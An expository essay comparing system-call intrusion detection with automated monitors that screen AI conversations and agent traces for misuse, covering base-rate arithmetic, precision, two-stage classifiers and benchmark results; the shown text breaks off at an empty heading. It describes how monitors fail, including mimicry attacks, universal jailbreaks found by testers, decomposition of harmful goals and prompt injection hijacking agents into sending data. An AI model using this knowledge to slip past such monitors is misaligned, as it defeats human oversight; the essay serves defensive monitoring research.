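# What system-call intrusion detection teaches about monitoring AI conversations for misuse

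## What the two kinds of monitor watch

Intrusion detection is the branch of computer security that deals with noticing attackers who have broken into a system or are trying to. Since 1996, one line of research has focused on system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, on the theory that a program under an attacker's control will make unusual ones. Companies that offer AI models to the public now have a similar task. They use automated systems to search users' conversations with the models for people who want help with something harmful, such as making a weapon or breaking into a network.

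In both cases, software reads an ordered record of events and decides, usually without human review, whether an attack is under way. System-call researchers had worked on this problem for more than two decades before chatbots came into wide use, and they published their failures as well as their successes. Whether AI companies should expect the same failures depends largely on how similar the two records are.

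### System calls and the trace an intruder leaves

An ordinary program can do arithmetic in its own memory, but it has no direct access to the disk, the network or other programs. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls all of those. When the program needs to open a file or start another program, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel checks that the program has the right to do this and then does the work. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". The set of different calls is small (about 180 in Unix in the mid-1990s and over 300 in Linux today), but a program can make several million calls in a short time. The operating system can log these calls in order, and a monitor reads this log, which is called the trace.

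A program does harm only through the system calls it makes while running, so a monitor can watch for damage by reading those calls. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) started from this idea and narrowed the monitoring to privileged programs, which run with the administrator's full rights over the machine. The program that delivers mail was one example. Such programs accept input from strangers, so an outsider who finds a flaw in one can send it input that it mishandles, take control of it while it runs, and inherit its rights.

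The takeover shows in the system calls because a server program normally makes them in short sequences that recur with little variation. Its code stays the same from day to day, the calls sit at fixed places in that code, and the program keeps doing the same few jobs. Injected code makes its own calls in its own order. An attack that injects nothing may still push the program into a branch it almost never takes, such as an error handler. An intruder who wants to use the new rights will probably have to start another program, which requires a system call.

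Forrest and colleagues named two kinds of intrusion that they expected their method to miss. In one, a race condition, the attacker grabs a file in the brief moment before a privileged program has locked it. The program doesn't detect this and makes its normal calls. In the other, an intruder logs in with somebody else's password and uses the machine much as that person would.

An intrusion detection system turns the trace into alarms. The 1996 version kept a list of short call patterns from normal runs of one program, and counted the patterns in a new trace that weren't on the list. How to respond to an alarm is a separate choice. The system can notify an administrator or act by itself. A later prototype from the same group slowed suspicious programs down, with longer delays for those that had recently made more unusual calls. Other products of the time scanned the data coming in over the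 network. *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, a review by Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji of the first decade or so of this research, argues for watching behaviour instead, because only running code can do damage and behaviour is harder to forge than data.

### Conversation monitors

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but some requests get past this training. Companies therefore also use conversation monitors, which are separate systems that read conversations and flag or block misuse. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitors for Google's Gemini models, these monitors are now standard for the most capable models. They add delay and computing expense because they run a second language model over the text.

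In plain chat, the trace consists of the user's messages and the model's replies. Many models now also work as agents: they run in a loop and call tools, for example to search the web or send an email, and the results come back into the conversation. An agent's trace therefore mixes text from the user, the model and outside sources, and its tool calls look much like system calls. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor of such traces by the part of the trace it sees, the points at which it gives a verdict, and the function it uses to score suspicion. The paper argues for monitoring the agent's own responses, since that is where harmful actions happen. System-call researchers made nearly the same argument for watching behaviour rather than input.

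*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitors at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In Anthropic's earlier system, an input classifier read the user's prompt before the model answered, and a separate output classifier read the answer as the model produced it. Testers got past this system with answers that looked harmless without the prompt. The company then built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This takes more compute, so a smaller classifier now screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious part to a better one. In one configuration, this was about a tenth of the traffic.

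OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier first decides only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about safety policy, places the reply in a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk part.

A monitor can also watch an account over time. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) recommends this technique for behaviour that breaks the rules only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. OpenAI worries about the same problem in cybersecurity, where a user can combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products to do harm. Splitting a harmful goal into parts that each look harmless is called decomposition.

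Providers can respond to a monitor's alarm in many ways. Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's answer, stop the answer, warn the user or close the account. OpenAI can also move an account to stricter settings or put it under extra monitoring. Some alarms go to people. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who look at a flagged conversation or account in context and then dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user, who can appeal. A mistake does much more harm when it closes a user's account than when it blocks a harmless question, which the user can rephrase. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for knowledge that has both good and bad uses.

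### Two ways to recognise an attack, and the value of memory

A monitor compares the trace with a model of normal behaviour or a description of forbidden behaviour. An anomaly detector learns what is normal and raises an alarm when the trace departs from it. The standard example is the 1996 system, which is based on the way the immune system distinguishes the body's own proteins from foreign ones. A rule-based detector raises an alarm when it finds something that a person has specified in advance as forbidden. Examples are a network scanner with a file of known attack patterns and a classifier that recognises requests for malware.

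An anomaly detector can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also flags harmless novelty. Forrest and colleagues found that many of the anomalies in their traces came from failed print jobs, misconfigured machines and mail that two accounts kept forwarding to each other. Rule-based detection doesn't flag harmless novelty, but it misses attacks its rules don't describe. Modern classifiers partly reduce this problem because they learn from examples and can recognise a forbidden request in words that nobody wrote down. But they are still built to detect harms that someone has described, and as Pramod and colleagues point out, no such description is ever complete.

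Separately, a monitor can be stateless or stateful. A stateless monitor judges each event by itself, as an input classifier does when it reads a single prompt. A stateful monitor also uses information it has kept from earlier events. The original system-call group used a simple stateful monitor that raised an alarm only when enough odd patterns had accumulated in a recent stretch of the trace. In AI conversation monitoring, a monitor that receives the conversation so far with every new message is stateful within that conversation, and a cross-account monitor combines evidence from several conversations or accounts.

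A monitor's memory also depends on whether the system can link requests to one another. OpenAI runs a second monitor on GPT-6 Astra that watches for the model exceeding its instructions. Some requests from software developers arrive without a lasting conversation identifier, and OpenAI reports that the system cannot connect these into a complete trajectory. The same gap would hamper any monitor looking for a user who spreads misuse over many requests.

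### Counting a monitor's mistakes

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, so it depends on whether an event is a single message or a whole conversation. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation of fifty harmless messages is then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. System-call monitors have this problem on a larger scale, since a single run of a program may contain millions of calls.

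Researchers and companies also differ widely in the false-positive rate they accept. Pramod and colleagues compare monitors at a rate of up to 10% per conversation, which allows 58 false alarms on the 583 harmless conversations in one part of their benchmark. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's live traffic in a trial run. That figure includes any true alarms, so it is close to an upper limit on the false ones. The units differ slightly, but the benchmark's limit is about 200 times higher, and a monitor that does well at one rate may do poorly at the other.

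Recall is the share of harmful events that raise an alarm. On OpenAI's own test set for GPT-5.6, the two-stage monitor had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. The set combines difficult cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators picked out, and synthetic conversations, so the cybersecurity figure is not the share of people misusing the model for hacking that the monitor catches. Nobody knows that share, because calculating it would require counting the people the monitor missed.

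The base rate is the share of all events that are harmful. OpenAI forecast that the output of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, would break OpenAI's harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns. The forecast relies on automatic labels, which OpenAI warns may be imprecise for rare behaviour, so it gives an order of magnitude for one kind of harm. The benchmark part with 583 harmless conversations has 582 harmful ones, a base rate of almost exactly half. Pramod and colleagues avoid the common F1 score because it changes with the base rate.

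Precision is the share of alarms that are true. If a mail-server monitor raises twenty alarms in a week, and the administrator traces nineteen to misconfigurations and one to an intruder, its precision that week is 5%. Precision determines whether the administrator keeps reading the alarms. A monitor's designer can measure recall and the false-positive rate in a laboratory, but precision also depends on the base rate of intrusions, which varies with where the monitor runs.

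### Where the comparison holds

Both kinds of monitor read events whose meaning depends on the events around them. Opening a file or starting a program is harmless by itself, but the intruder in the mail server stood out by making such calls in an order that the server never produced. Timing also matters in both fields. In an example from Pramod and colleagues, an agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 71 is useless because the data has already been sent, while an alarm at message 1 stops an agent that has done nothing wrong.

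Attacks are rare in both settings, and few people are available to check alarms. Forrest and colleagues observed that most anomaly detection systems produce more alerts than users or administrators can easily handle, and the problem grows when one organisation runs many copies of a system. AI companies have the same shortage of reviewers at a larger scale. Pramod and colleagues include this constraint in their definition of the task. The company has a fixed limit on false alarms, and the monitor should catch as much misuse as it can within that limit.

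Both kinds of monitor also face opponents who adapt. The system-call researchers released their data and software, and other groups used them to devise mimicry attacks, which leave a trace that the monitor accepts as normal. Testers and real attackers also look for ways to get past conversation monitors. Before the release of GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat the safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. The testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, which outsiders cannot. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expected to find more.

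### Where it is weak

System calls come from a small, fixed set. About 1,500 patterns were enough to describe one and a half million calls by the mail program of 1996, and a pattern outside that list was a sign of possible intrusion. People can phrase the same request in endlessly many ways, and almost any conversation of some length contains sentences that no monitor has processed before, so new wording is not evidence of misuse.

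This difference is smaller than it looks. An agent's tool calls come from a limited set, so they are closer to system calls than chat is. And the alphabet of system calls was small partly because Forrest and colleagues chose to ignore the arguments, such as which file a program opens, which make system calls open-ended too.

The difference in habits seems more serious. A mail server does a few jobs in much the same way every day. An AI model has millions of users who differ from one another, and any of them may ask about recipes, tax law and virology in one afternoon. Before intrusion detection turned to system calls, its anomaly detectors mostly profiled human users, and critics often faulted them for high false-positive rates because people behave erratically. Forrest and colleagues moved to programs partly to escape that problem. Even programs varied between sites. Only 29% of the distinct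 call sequences in the normal profile of a printing program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also appeared in the profile of the same program at the University of New Mexico. For a conversation monitor designed to learn normal behaviour, the discouraging record of user profiling is a closer precedent than the success with mail servers.

The two kinds of monitor also face different attackers. A hijacked server behaved normally until the attack changed its behavior. A user who wants help with a weapon may want it from the first message, in which case the conversation has no earlier, innocent part to compare with. The closest equivalent in intrusion detection is an intruder with a stolen password, one of the two cases that Forrest and colleagues expected to miss, and even that intruder could be compared with the habits of the account's real owner.

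The likeness fits prompt injection well if we treat the AI model as the hijacked program and the user as the outsider who hijacks it. In prompt injection, hidden instructions in a web page or an email divert an agent halfway through a legitimate task. The likeness fits decomposition poorly, because a model that answers one harmless-looking part of a harmful project is doing the same thing it does for other users, just as the privileged program in a race-condition attack makes its normal calls.

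An attack on an AI service is also harder to define. Running an intruder's code on a mail server is an intrusion whatever the intruder had in mind. But a security engineer and a criminal can send an AI model the same request to find a flaw in a piece of software, and OpenAI runs a separate access programme for verified defenders because the text alone does not show whether a request is an attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) want to extend the monitoring of ordinary computers to AI applications, but in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* they concede that faults in conventional software tend to show explicit symptoms, while threats to language models often depend on context.

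Finally, the two kinds of monitor learn different things. The system-call monitors of Forrest and colleagues learned only normal behaviour and had no description of attacks. Most conversation monitors are not anomaly detectors of this kind. Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on synthetic examples that it generates from a constitution, a written set of rules about what is and is not allowed, and OpenAI's second-stage monitor works from a taxonomy of threats. Some methods do look for anomalies, though. Anthropic compares spikes in an account's activity with typical usage, and Zhang and colleagues propose representing queries numerically by meaning and measuring how far a new query lies from past harmless ones.

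So a finding about system-call monitors does not apply to conversation monitors just because both read sequences, and each lesson needs its own argument. The argument about base rates is short, because the arithmetic that links base rate and precision is the same for any device that raises alarms, whatever it has learned. Mimicry needs a longer argument, because an attacker has to look normal to evade an anomaly detector but only has to avoid matching the described harms to evade a classifier that looks for them.

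## Theory: why rare misuse makes most alarms false

A monitor that seldom makes mistakes can still raise alarms that are nearly all false. Harmless events are so much more common than harmful ones that false alarms on a tiny share of them can far outnumber the true alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) explains what this means for computer security. The fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare the thing it detects is.

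### From error rates to precision

Precision follows from three numbers: the base rate b, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. Out of N events, bN are harmful, and the monitor flags brN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and the monitor flags (1 − b)fN of those. N cancels from the ratio of true alarms to all alarms, which leaves:

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for reasoning back from a piece of evidence to its probable cause. It is easier to use as a ratio:

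true alarms / false alarms = b/(1 − b) × r/f

The designer of a monitor cannot control b/(1 − b), the ratio of harmful to harmless events, and can only improve r/f, which is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag a harmful event than a harmless one. If one event in 10,000 is harmful, r/f must be about 10,000 for half the alarms to be true.

Axelsson introduced the point with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do 9,999 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

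Better recall helps little. Raising it from 70% to the maximum of 100% improves the ratio of true to false alarms by a factor of 1.4, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 improves that ratio by a factor of 100.

### Axelsson's installation

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its computers write about 1,000,000 audit records a day, which log what users and programs have done. The site has two intrusions a day, and each affects ten records. So about 20 in every 1,000,000 records are part of an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

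Suppose a monitor catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Its precision is 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.00001), or about 66%. (The 1999 text misprints this as "0.66%"; the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), corrects it.) With a recall of 0.7, which Axelsson thought more realistic, precision is still about 58%. But with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, even if the monitor catches every intrusion. Axelsson treated ten records as one event, which gives the site 100,000 events a day. At that volume, this last monitor would raise about 100 false alarms and two true ones a day.

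Most of the inputs are assumptions. Axelsson said figures on real intrusion attempts were hard to find, but one or two a day did not seem unreasonable. The million records are an order-of-magnitude estimate for a site of that size with detailed logging. The figure of ten records per intrusion is better supported, since it comes from an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave on SunOS, a version of Unix.

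Axelsson also assumed that the site's single security officer, who probably has other duties, would tolerate at most about one false alarm for each true one. Nobody had tested this in computer security. The nearest evidence, from operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, suggested that most people would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

Axelsson's well-known conclusion that a monitor needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 per event depends on this guess. At that rate the officer gets about three alarms a day and could easily check them all, so the limit comes from the officer's trust in the alarms rather than from workload. An officer willing to check ten false alarms for each true one could accept a rate of about 1 in 7,000, which is still demanding but 14 times looser.

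Axelsson compared the requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. At this site, between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be true. All the detectors that built statistical profiles of normal behaviour were in this group. Two detectors that Warrender and colleagues had tried on system calls came close to meeting the requirement, although Axelsson warned that those results depended on one way of selecting the data. Axelsson added that nobody had proved the requirement impossible to meet.

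An operator at such a site learns very little from the absence of an alarm. An event that raises no alarm has a more than 99.998% chance of being harmless, but so does an event picked at random.

### One harmful conversation in 10,000

The same arithmetic applies to an AI chat service. The figures in this example are illustrative and describe no real company.

Suppose a monitor reads each turn of a conversation and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless turns. If every conversation has 20 turns and the errors are independent, 1.98% of harmless conversations set off at least one false alarm. Suppose also that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that the monitor flags 90% of those at some point.

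Out of a million conversations, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags about 19,800 of the 999,900 harmless ones. That makes 220 false alarms for every true one, and a precision of less than half a percent. If human reviewers took five minutes to check each alarm, they would spend about 18 hours on false alarms for each harmful conversation they found.

### What counts as one event

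In this example, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per turn became 2% per conversation. The increase is larger when false alarms are spread across many conversations than when they are concentrated in a few.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured the effect for detectors of prompt injection, which screen the text that an agent's tools return. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for two collections of agent tasks without any attack, so every alarm was false. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with tasks such as banking and travel booking, one detector flagged 3.5% of tool outputs but at least one output in 12.4% of tasks. Another flagged 30.1% of outputs and at least one output in 69.1% of tasks. With an average of three or four outputs per task, the simple calculation, which assumes independent errors, gives about 12% and 71%, close to the measured rates.

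Assuming that errors are independent works badly on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. The first detector flagged 5.1% of outputs there but only 6.8% of tasks. With independent errors, it would have flagged about 11% of tasks, but its false alarms tended to fall in the same tasks.

False alarms seem likely to bunch together in chat as well, because people stay on a subject. A nurse who asks about overdoses may set off the monitor in ten turns out of 20. In the extreme case, the monitor flags every turn of a few harmless conversations and no turns in the other harmless ones. The 0.1% of turns that are wrongly flagged then fall in only 0.1% of conversations, and the monitor wrongly flags 11 conversations for each one it rightly flags, instead of 220. However, a small number of innocent users then get all the false alarms.

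The unit also changes the base rate. If conversations average 20 turns and a harmful one has four harmful turns, then one harmful conversation in 10,000 means one harmful turn in 50,000. A base rate per conversation therefore can't be used in the same formula as a false-positive rate per turn.

Monitors with the same precision can create different workloads. At Axelsson's site, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 gives one false alarm a day if the monitor judges ten records at a time, and ten a day if it judges each record separately. Precision is 66% either way, because judging records separately also raises the number of true alarms per intrusion from one to ten. Axelsson admitted to having skirted this problem by fixing the unit at ten records, and thought that different detectors and kinds of intrusion would need different units.

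### A second stage

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a first monitor that takes little compute and passes suspicious traffic to a better one. Suppose the second monitor in the illustrative chat service keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. The 90 true alarms become 81 and the 19,800 false ones become 198. Precision rises from under half a percent to about 29%, but the second monitor dismisses nine harmful conversations that the first had caught.

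The second stage's 1% false-positive rate is easy to get wrong because it has to hold for the conversations that the first stage flagged by mistake, which are not typical. Many come from virology students, novelists and security engineers, whose questions may trigger the second monitor for the same reasons they triggered the first. A second stage with a false-positive rate of 1% on ordinary traffic might flag 20% of these harder cases, which would leave about 3,960 false alarms and a precision of 2%. The gain in precision from 0.5% to 29% depends almost entirely on how different the two monitors' mistakes are.

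There is some evidence that monitors share mistakes. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, ran one monitoring prompt on two language models, Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The verdicts agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this agreement comes from both models being right, but given the study's error rates, two monitors with independent mistakes would reach a kappa of about 0.5 at most. The result doesn't separate shared false alarms from shared misses, and two stages with different prompts and training might share fewer mistakes.

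### Waiting for more evidence

The operator of a monitor can also wait after the first alarm to see whether the same user sets off another. Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008) analysed this choice in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*. Hackers are a small proportion of the users in their model, so a firm that acts on every signal pays for many false alarms. If it ignores the signals, it has wasted its money on the detector. They used dynamic programming, a method for finding the best series of decisions over time, to calculate how long the firm should wait after a signal before acting.

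The best policy was difficult to apply in many situations, so Ögüt and colleagues also derived a simpler "myopic" one that doesn't plan ahead. In their simulations, it did better than policies common in practice, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of signals. The simulations used a model of a firm, so they don't show how much a real firm would gain by timing its response instead of counting signals.

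In the chat example, suppose the operator acts only when at least two turns of the same conversation raise alarms. If false alarms are independent, only about 190 harmless conversations in a million reach two alarms, compared with 19,800 that reach one. Suppose each harmful conversation has four turns that reveal the harm, and the monitor catches each with a probability of 44%, which gives the same 90% chance of at least one alarm as before. The chance of two or more is then 59%. Precision rises to about 24%, close to the figure with the second stage, but the operator now misses 41 out of 100 harmful conversations instead of 10.

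Bunching also reduces this gain. The nurse who sets off one false alarm will probably set off another, so a second alarm from the same user adds little evidence that the first was true.

Waiting for a second alarm also lets a harmful user keep getting answers, and a user who needs only one answer may never raise a second alarm. Waiting therefore suits harms that build up over many steps, such as a long fraud campaign, much better than harms that a single reply can cause.

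The operator doesn't have to fix the number of alarms in advance. In *A Network Security Classification Game*, a defender watches an attacker and must decide whether it is a spy or a spammer. If the defender can choose after each observation whether to continue, the best response is a sequential probability ratio test. The test keeps a running score, which rises when an observation is more likely from a spy and falls when it is more likely from a spammer. The defender decides as soon as the score crosses an upper or a lower limit, so clear cases end sooner than doubtful ones. For a conversation monitor, a low base rate would mean a low starting score, so the rarer the misuse, the more evidence the monitor needs to reach the upper limit.

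### Measurements on AI agents

Abbasi and colleagues tested how detectors of hijacked agents would perform if hijackings were rare. They also reviewed eleven published evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share.

Many evaluations summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The detector gives every session a suspicion score, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Because AUROC always compares one attacked session with one harmless session, it doesn't depend on how rare attacks are.

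One detector in the study is a simple statistical classifier based on which tools an agent called and on features such as session length. It had an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions. At the threshold Abbasi and colleagues set on training data, it caught 77% of attacked sessions and flagged 19% of harmless ones. If half the sessions were attacks, its precision would be 80%. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. At 0.1%, it would be 0.4%, or about 250 false alarms for every true one.

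The error rates were measured, and the precisions are calculated from them with the formula above. The 2% is an assumption, because Abbasi and colleagues expect the real share of successful hijackings to be small but don't know what it is.

Other detectors did better, but not reliably. One that read the full text of each session flagged no harmless sessions on AgentDrift, but it had learned the templates that generated the data, and it did no better than chance on AgentDojo. A ready-made monitoring prompt from Meta, which needs no training, ranked AgentDojo sessions well. When run with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at a 2% attack rate, its precision (the share of alarms that were real attacks) was 0.32 on AgentDojo but 0.054 on AgentDrift.

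The choice of harmless cases mattered as much as the attack rate. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The simple classifier flagged 39% of these, compared with 12% of ordinary harmless sessions. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.039 when all the harmless sessions were hard negatives, 0.076 when 27% were, and 0.117 when none were. A developer could therefore triple the reported precision by choosing easier harmless cases, without changing the detector.

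Harmless prompts from real users seem harder to classify correctly than curated ones. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set the thresholds of several jailbreak detectors so that each flagged 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. On harmless prompts from real users, one of these detectors flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four language models it ran on. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but on one of the models the detector's average recall fell from 97% to 57%. Harmless prompts that imitate the form of a jailbreak are harder still. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of monitoring systems, every specialised jailbreak detector flagged more than 25% of them on average.

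Training data can reduce this weakness. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), adding harmless counterparts of attacks to the training set cut false alarms on such counterparts from 57% to 22%. A rate of 22% is still far too high for a monitor that looks for rare events.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) also measures monitors at a realistic base rate. Its 1,000 synthetic action sequences come in pairs, one ethical and one leading up to an unethical act, and the monitor sees only the steps before that act. The base-rate test assumes that 8% of cases are harmful. At that rate, if a monitor has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, only 44% of its alarms are correct.

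To count as informative in this test, a monitor had to miss no more than 25% of the unethical cases and have a precision of at least 70%. No model met both conditions. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but its precision was 35%. GPT-5.4 made no false alarms but missed 31%. A version of Qwen3-30B came closest to passing, with a precision of 89% and a miss rate of 27%.

This looks much more encouraging than the results for hijacked agents, but it depends on a very high base rate of 8%. That figure comes from the share of chatbot queries that are malicious, and *PreAct-Bench* uses it only as a proxy for the share of agents that misbehave. OpenAI forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns, a rate almost a thousand times lower, though it covers just one kind of harm. The Qwen model's results imply a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, its precision would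 be about 9%.

GPT-5.4's perfect score doesn't show that it would raise few enough false alarms when misuse is rare, because a small benchmark can only show that a monitor raises too many. A monitor that makes no mistakes on n harmless cases may still have a false-positive rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Even with 1,000 harmless cases, the rate could be 0.3%, which would mean a precision of about 2% if one case in 10,000 were harmful. Confirming a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

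Better models don't necessarily solve the problem. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, asked language models to find hidden manipulation in chatbot answers without telling them what kind to look for. GPT-5.4 flagged 10% of the harmless answers, down from 19% for the older GPT-4.1, but it missed 27% of the manipulative ones, up from 20%. The ratio r/f therefore rose only from about 4 to about 7, while a base rate of 1 in 10,000 requires a ratio in the thousands.

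### When low precision is acceptable

Axelsson's argument is about a security officer who reads every alarm and loses trust in them when most are false. If software responds automatically, that problem doesn't arise, and a user with a harmless question cares about the false-positive rate, which is their chance of being blocked. A service could have a precision of 1%, meaning that only 1% of its alarms are correct, and still leave nearly all its users undisturbed.

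The precision an operator needs depends on how it responds to alarms. Let B be the benefit of acting against a harmful conversation and C the damage done by acting against a harmless one. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile if precision is above C/(B + C). If the response is to block the answer and B is 1,000 times C, this threshold is about 0.1%. The one-stage chat monitor exceeds it even with 220 false alarms for every true one. If the response is to close the account, B may be only ten times C. The threshold is then 9%, which the same monitor can reach only with a second stage or some other source of evidence.

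This reply works well for single answers in a chat, where the user can rephrase and continue. Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of traffic in its trial, which suggests that blocking can be so rare that most people never notice it. The reply is weaker for agents, because one blocked tool output can stop a whole task. In Liu's test, a detector that flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) adds that such interruptions make people trust the safeguard less. B also shrinks if the harmful user, too, can rephrase and get the answer on the second attempt.

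The other reply is that the base rate varies within a service. Suppose that, in the chat example, all accounts are equally active and 1% of them produce half of the harmful conversations. Among those accounts, one conversation in 200 is harmful, and the same monitor raises about four false alarms for every true one. Among the remaining 99%, it raises more than 400 false alarms for every true one. An operator with few reviewers could send them only the alarms from the first group and find half of the harmful conversations the monitor catches, with about 1% of the work.

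To do this, the operator needs a way to identify the group other than the monitor's own alarms, such as misuse a reviewer has confirmed. Otherwise, false alarms can put a user with unusual but innocent interests into the group, and being in it then brings that user more suspicion. People who intend harm can also leave the group by opening new accounts. Even within the group, 199 out of 200 conversations are harmless.

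## Laboratory tests on system calls and on agents' tool calls

Calculations about rare events set a target for a monitor, but we have to measure how close a design comes to it. We begin with system-call monitors because the first one was simple enough to work through by hand, and its inventors released their data, which let other groups later find out why it had worked.

### A window that slides along the trace

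The detector that Forrest and colleagues published in 1996 first reads traces of a program running normally and records which system calls follow which within a few places. It then reads a new trace and counts the combinations it has not recorded.

Their own small example uses a window of four calls. Suppose a program normally makes these eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

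Here *mmap* maps a file into the program's memory, and *getrlimit* looks up how much of a resource the program may use. The detector places its window over the first four calls and records that *read* came one place after *open*, and *mmap* came two and three places after it. It then moves the window along by one call, records what came after *read*, and continues to the end of the trace. When *open* comes up again, the detector adds the new followers to the old ones. By the end, it allows *read* or *getrlimit* one place after *open*, only *mmap* two places after, and *mmap* or *close* three places after.

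Now the program produces a trace in which only the fourth call differs, with *open* in place of *mmap*. Four pairs in this trace are new to the detector: *open* one place after *open*, *open* three places after *open*, *open* two places after *read*, and *getrlimit* two places after *open*. A trace of L calls contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs at most k places apart. With eight calls and k = 3, there are 18 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4 out of 18, or 22%.

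One wrong call produced four mismatches because the detector checks every pair that includes it. This helps it detect brief attacks. But because the detector stores pairs rather than whole sequences, it also accepts new sequences if it has stored every pair in them. The group dropped this looser method two years later, and the change turned out to have a large effect on false alarms.

### The mail-server experiment

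For the main test, Forrest and colleagues traced *sendmail*, the Unix program that sends and receives mail. They wrote 112 messages to exercise all of the program's normal behavior, rather than watching real users. The messages ran from one line to 300,000 bytes. Some came in bursts of up to 20, some bounced or were forwarded, and some contained encrypted text. Sendmail made over 1.5 million system calls while handling them. With a window of six, the database held only about 1,500 entries, each a pair of calls at a given distance. Nearly all of the entries appeared within the first 3,000 calls.

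The method depends on the database containing only a small fraction of the possible sequences. If sendmail produced every possible sequence, nothing it did could look abnormal. Forrest and colleagues estimated that their database covered about 0.00005% of the possible patterns, although they acknowledged that sendmail's code could never produce most of the others.

They then compared other traces with the database. These are the shares of mismatches for a window of six:

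| Trace | Mismatches |
|---|---|
| Listing files in detail (*ls -l*) | 32.1% |
| Transferring files (*ftp*) | 31.5% |
| Testing a network connection (*ping*) | 14.2% |
| Web server (*httpd*) | 4.8% |
| Sunsendmailcp attack | 4.1% |
| Syslog attack, four runs | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Mail-forwarding loop, no attack | 1.8% |
| Sm5x attack, failed | 1.7% |
| Lprcp attack on the printing program, against that program's own database | 1.4% |
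| Sm565a attack, failed | 0.4% |
| Decode attack | 0.3% |

The attacks differed from normal behavior much less than other programs did, presumably because a hijacked mail program still spends most of its time handling mail. The decode attack, which abused a leftover mail address in old installations, stood out least, with 24 mismatches in the whole trace.

The forwarding loop is a bigger problem for the method because it was only a configuration mistake, yet it stood out more than the decode attack and one of the syslog runs. No threshold on this percentage could catch all the attacks on sendmail and ignore the loop. An administrator would want to know about the loop, but not to be told that an intruder had caused it.

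Whenever a normal message produced a mismatch, Forrest and colleagues added it to the database, and they continued until normal messages produced none. This guaranteed a false-positive rate of zero, so the experiment could not measure false alarms.

### False alarms in live use

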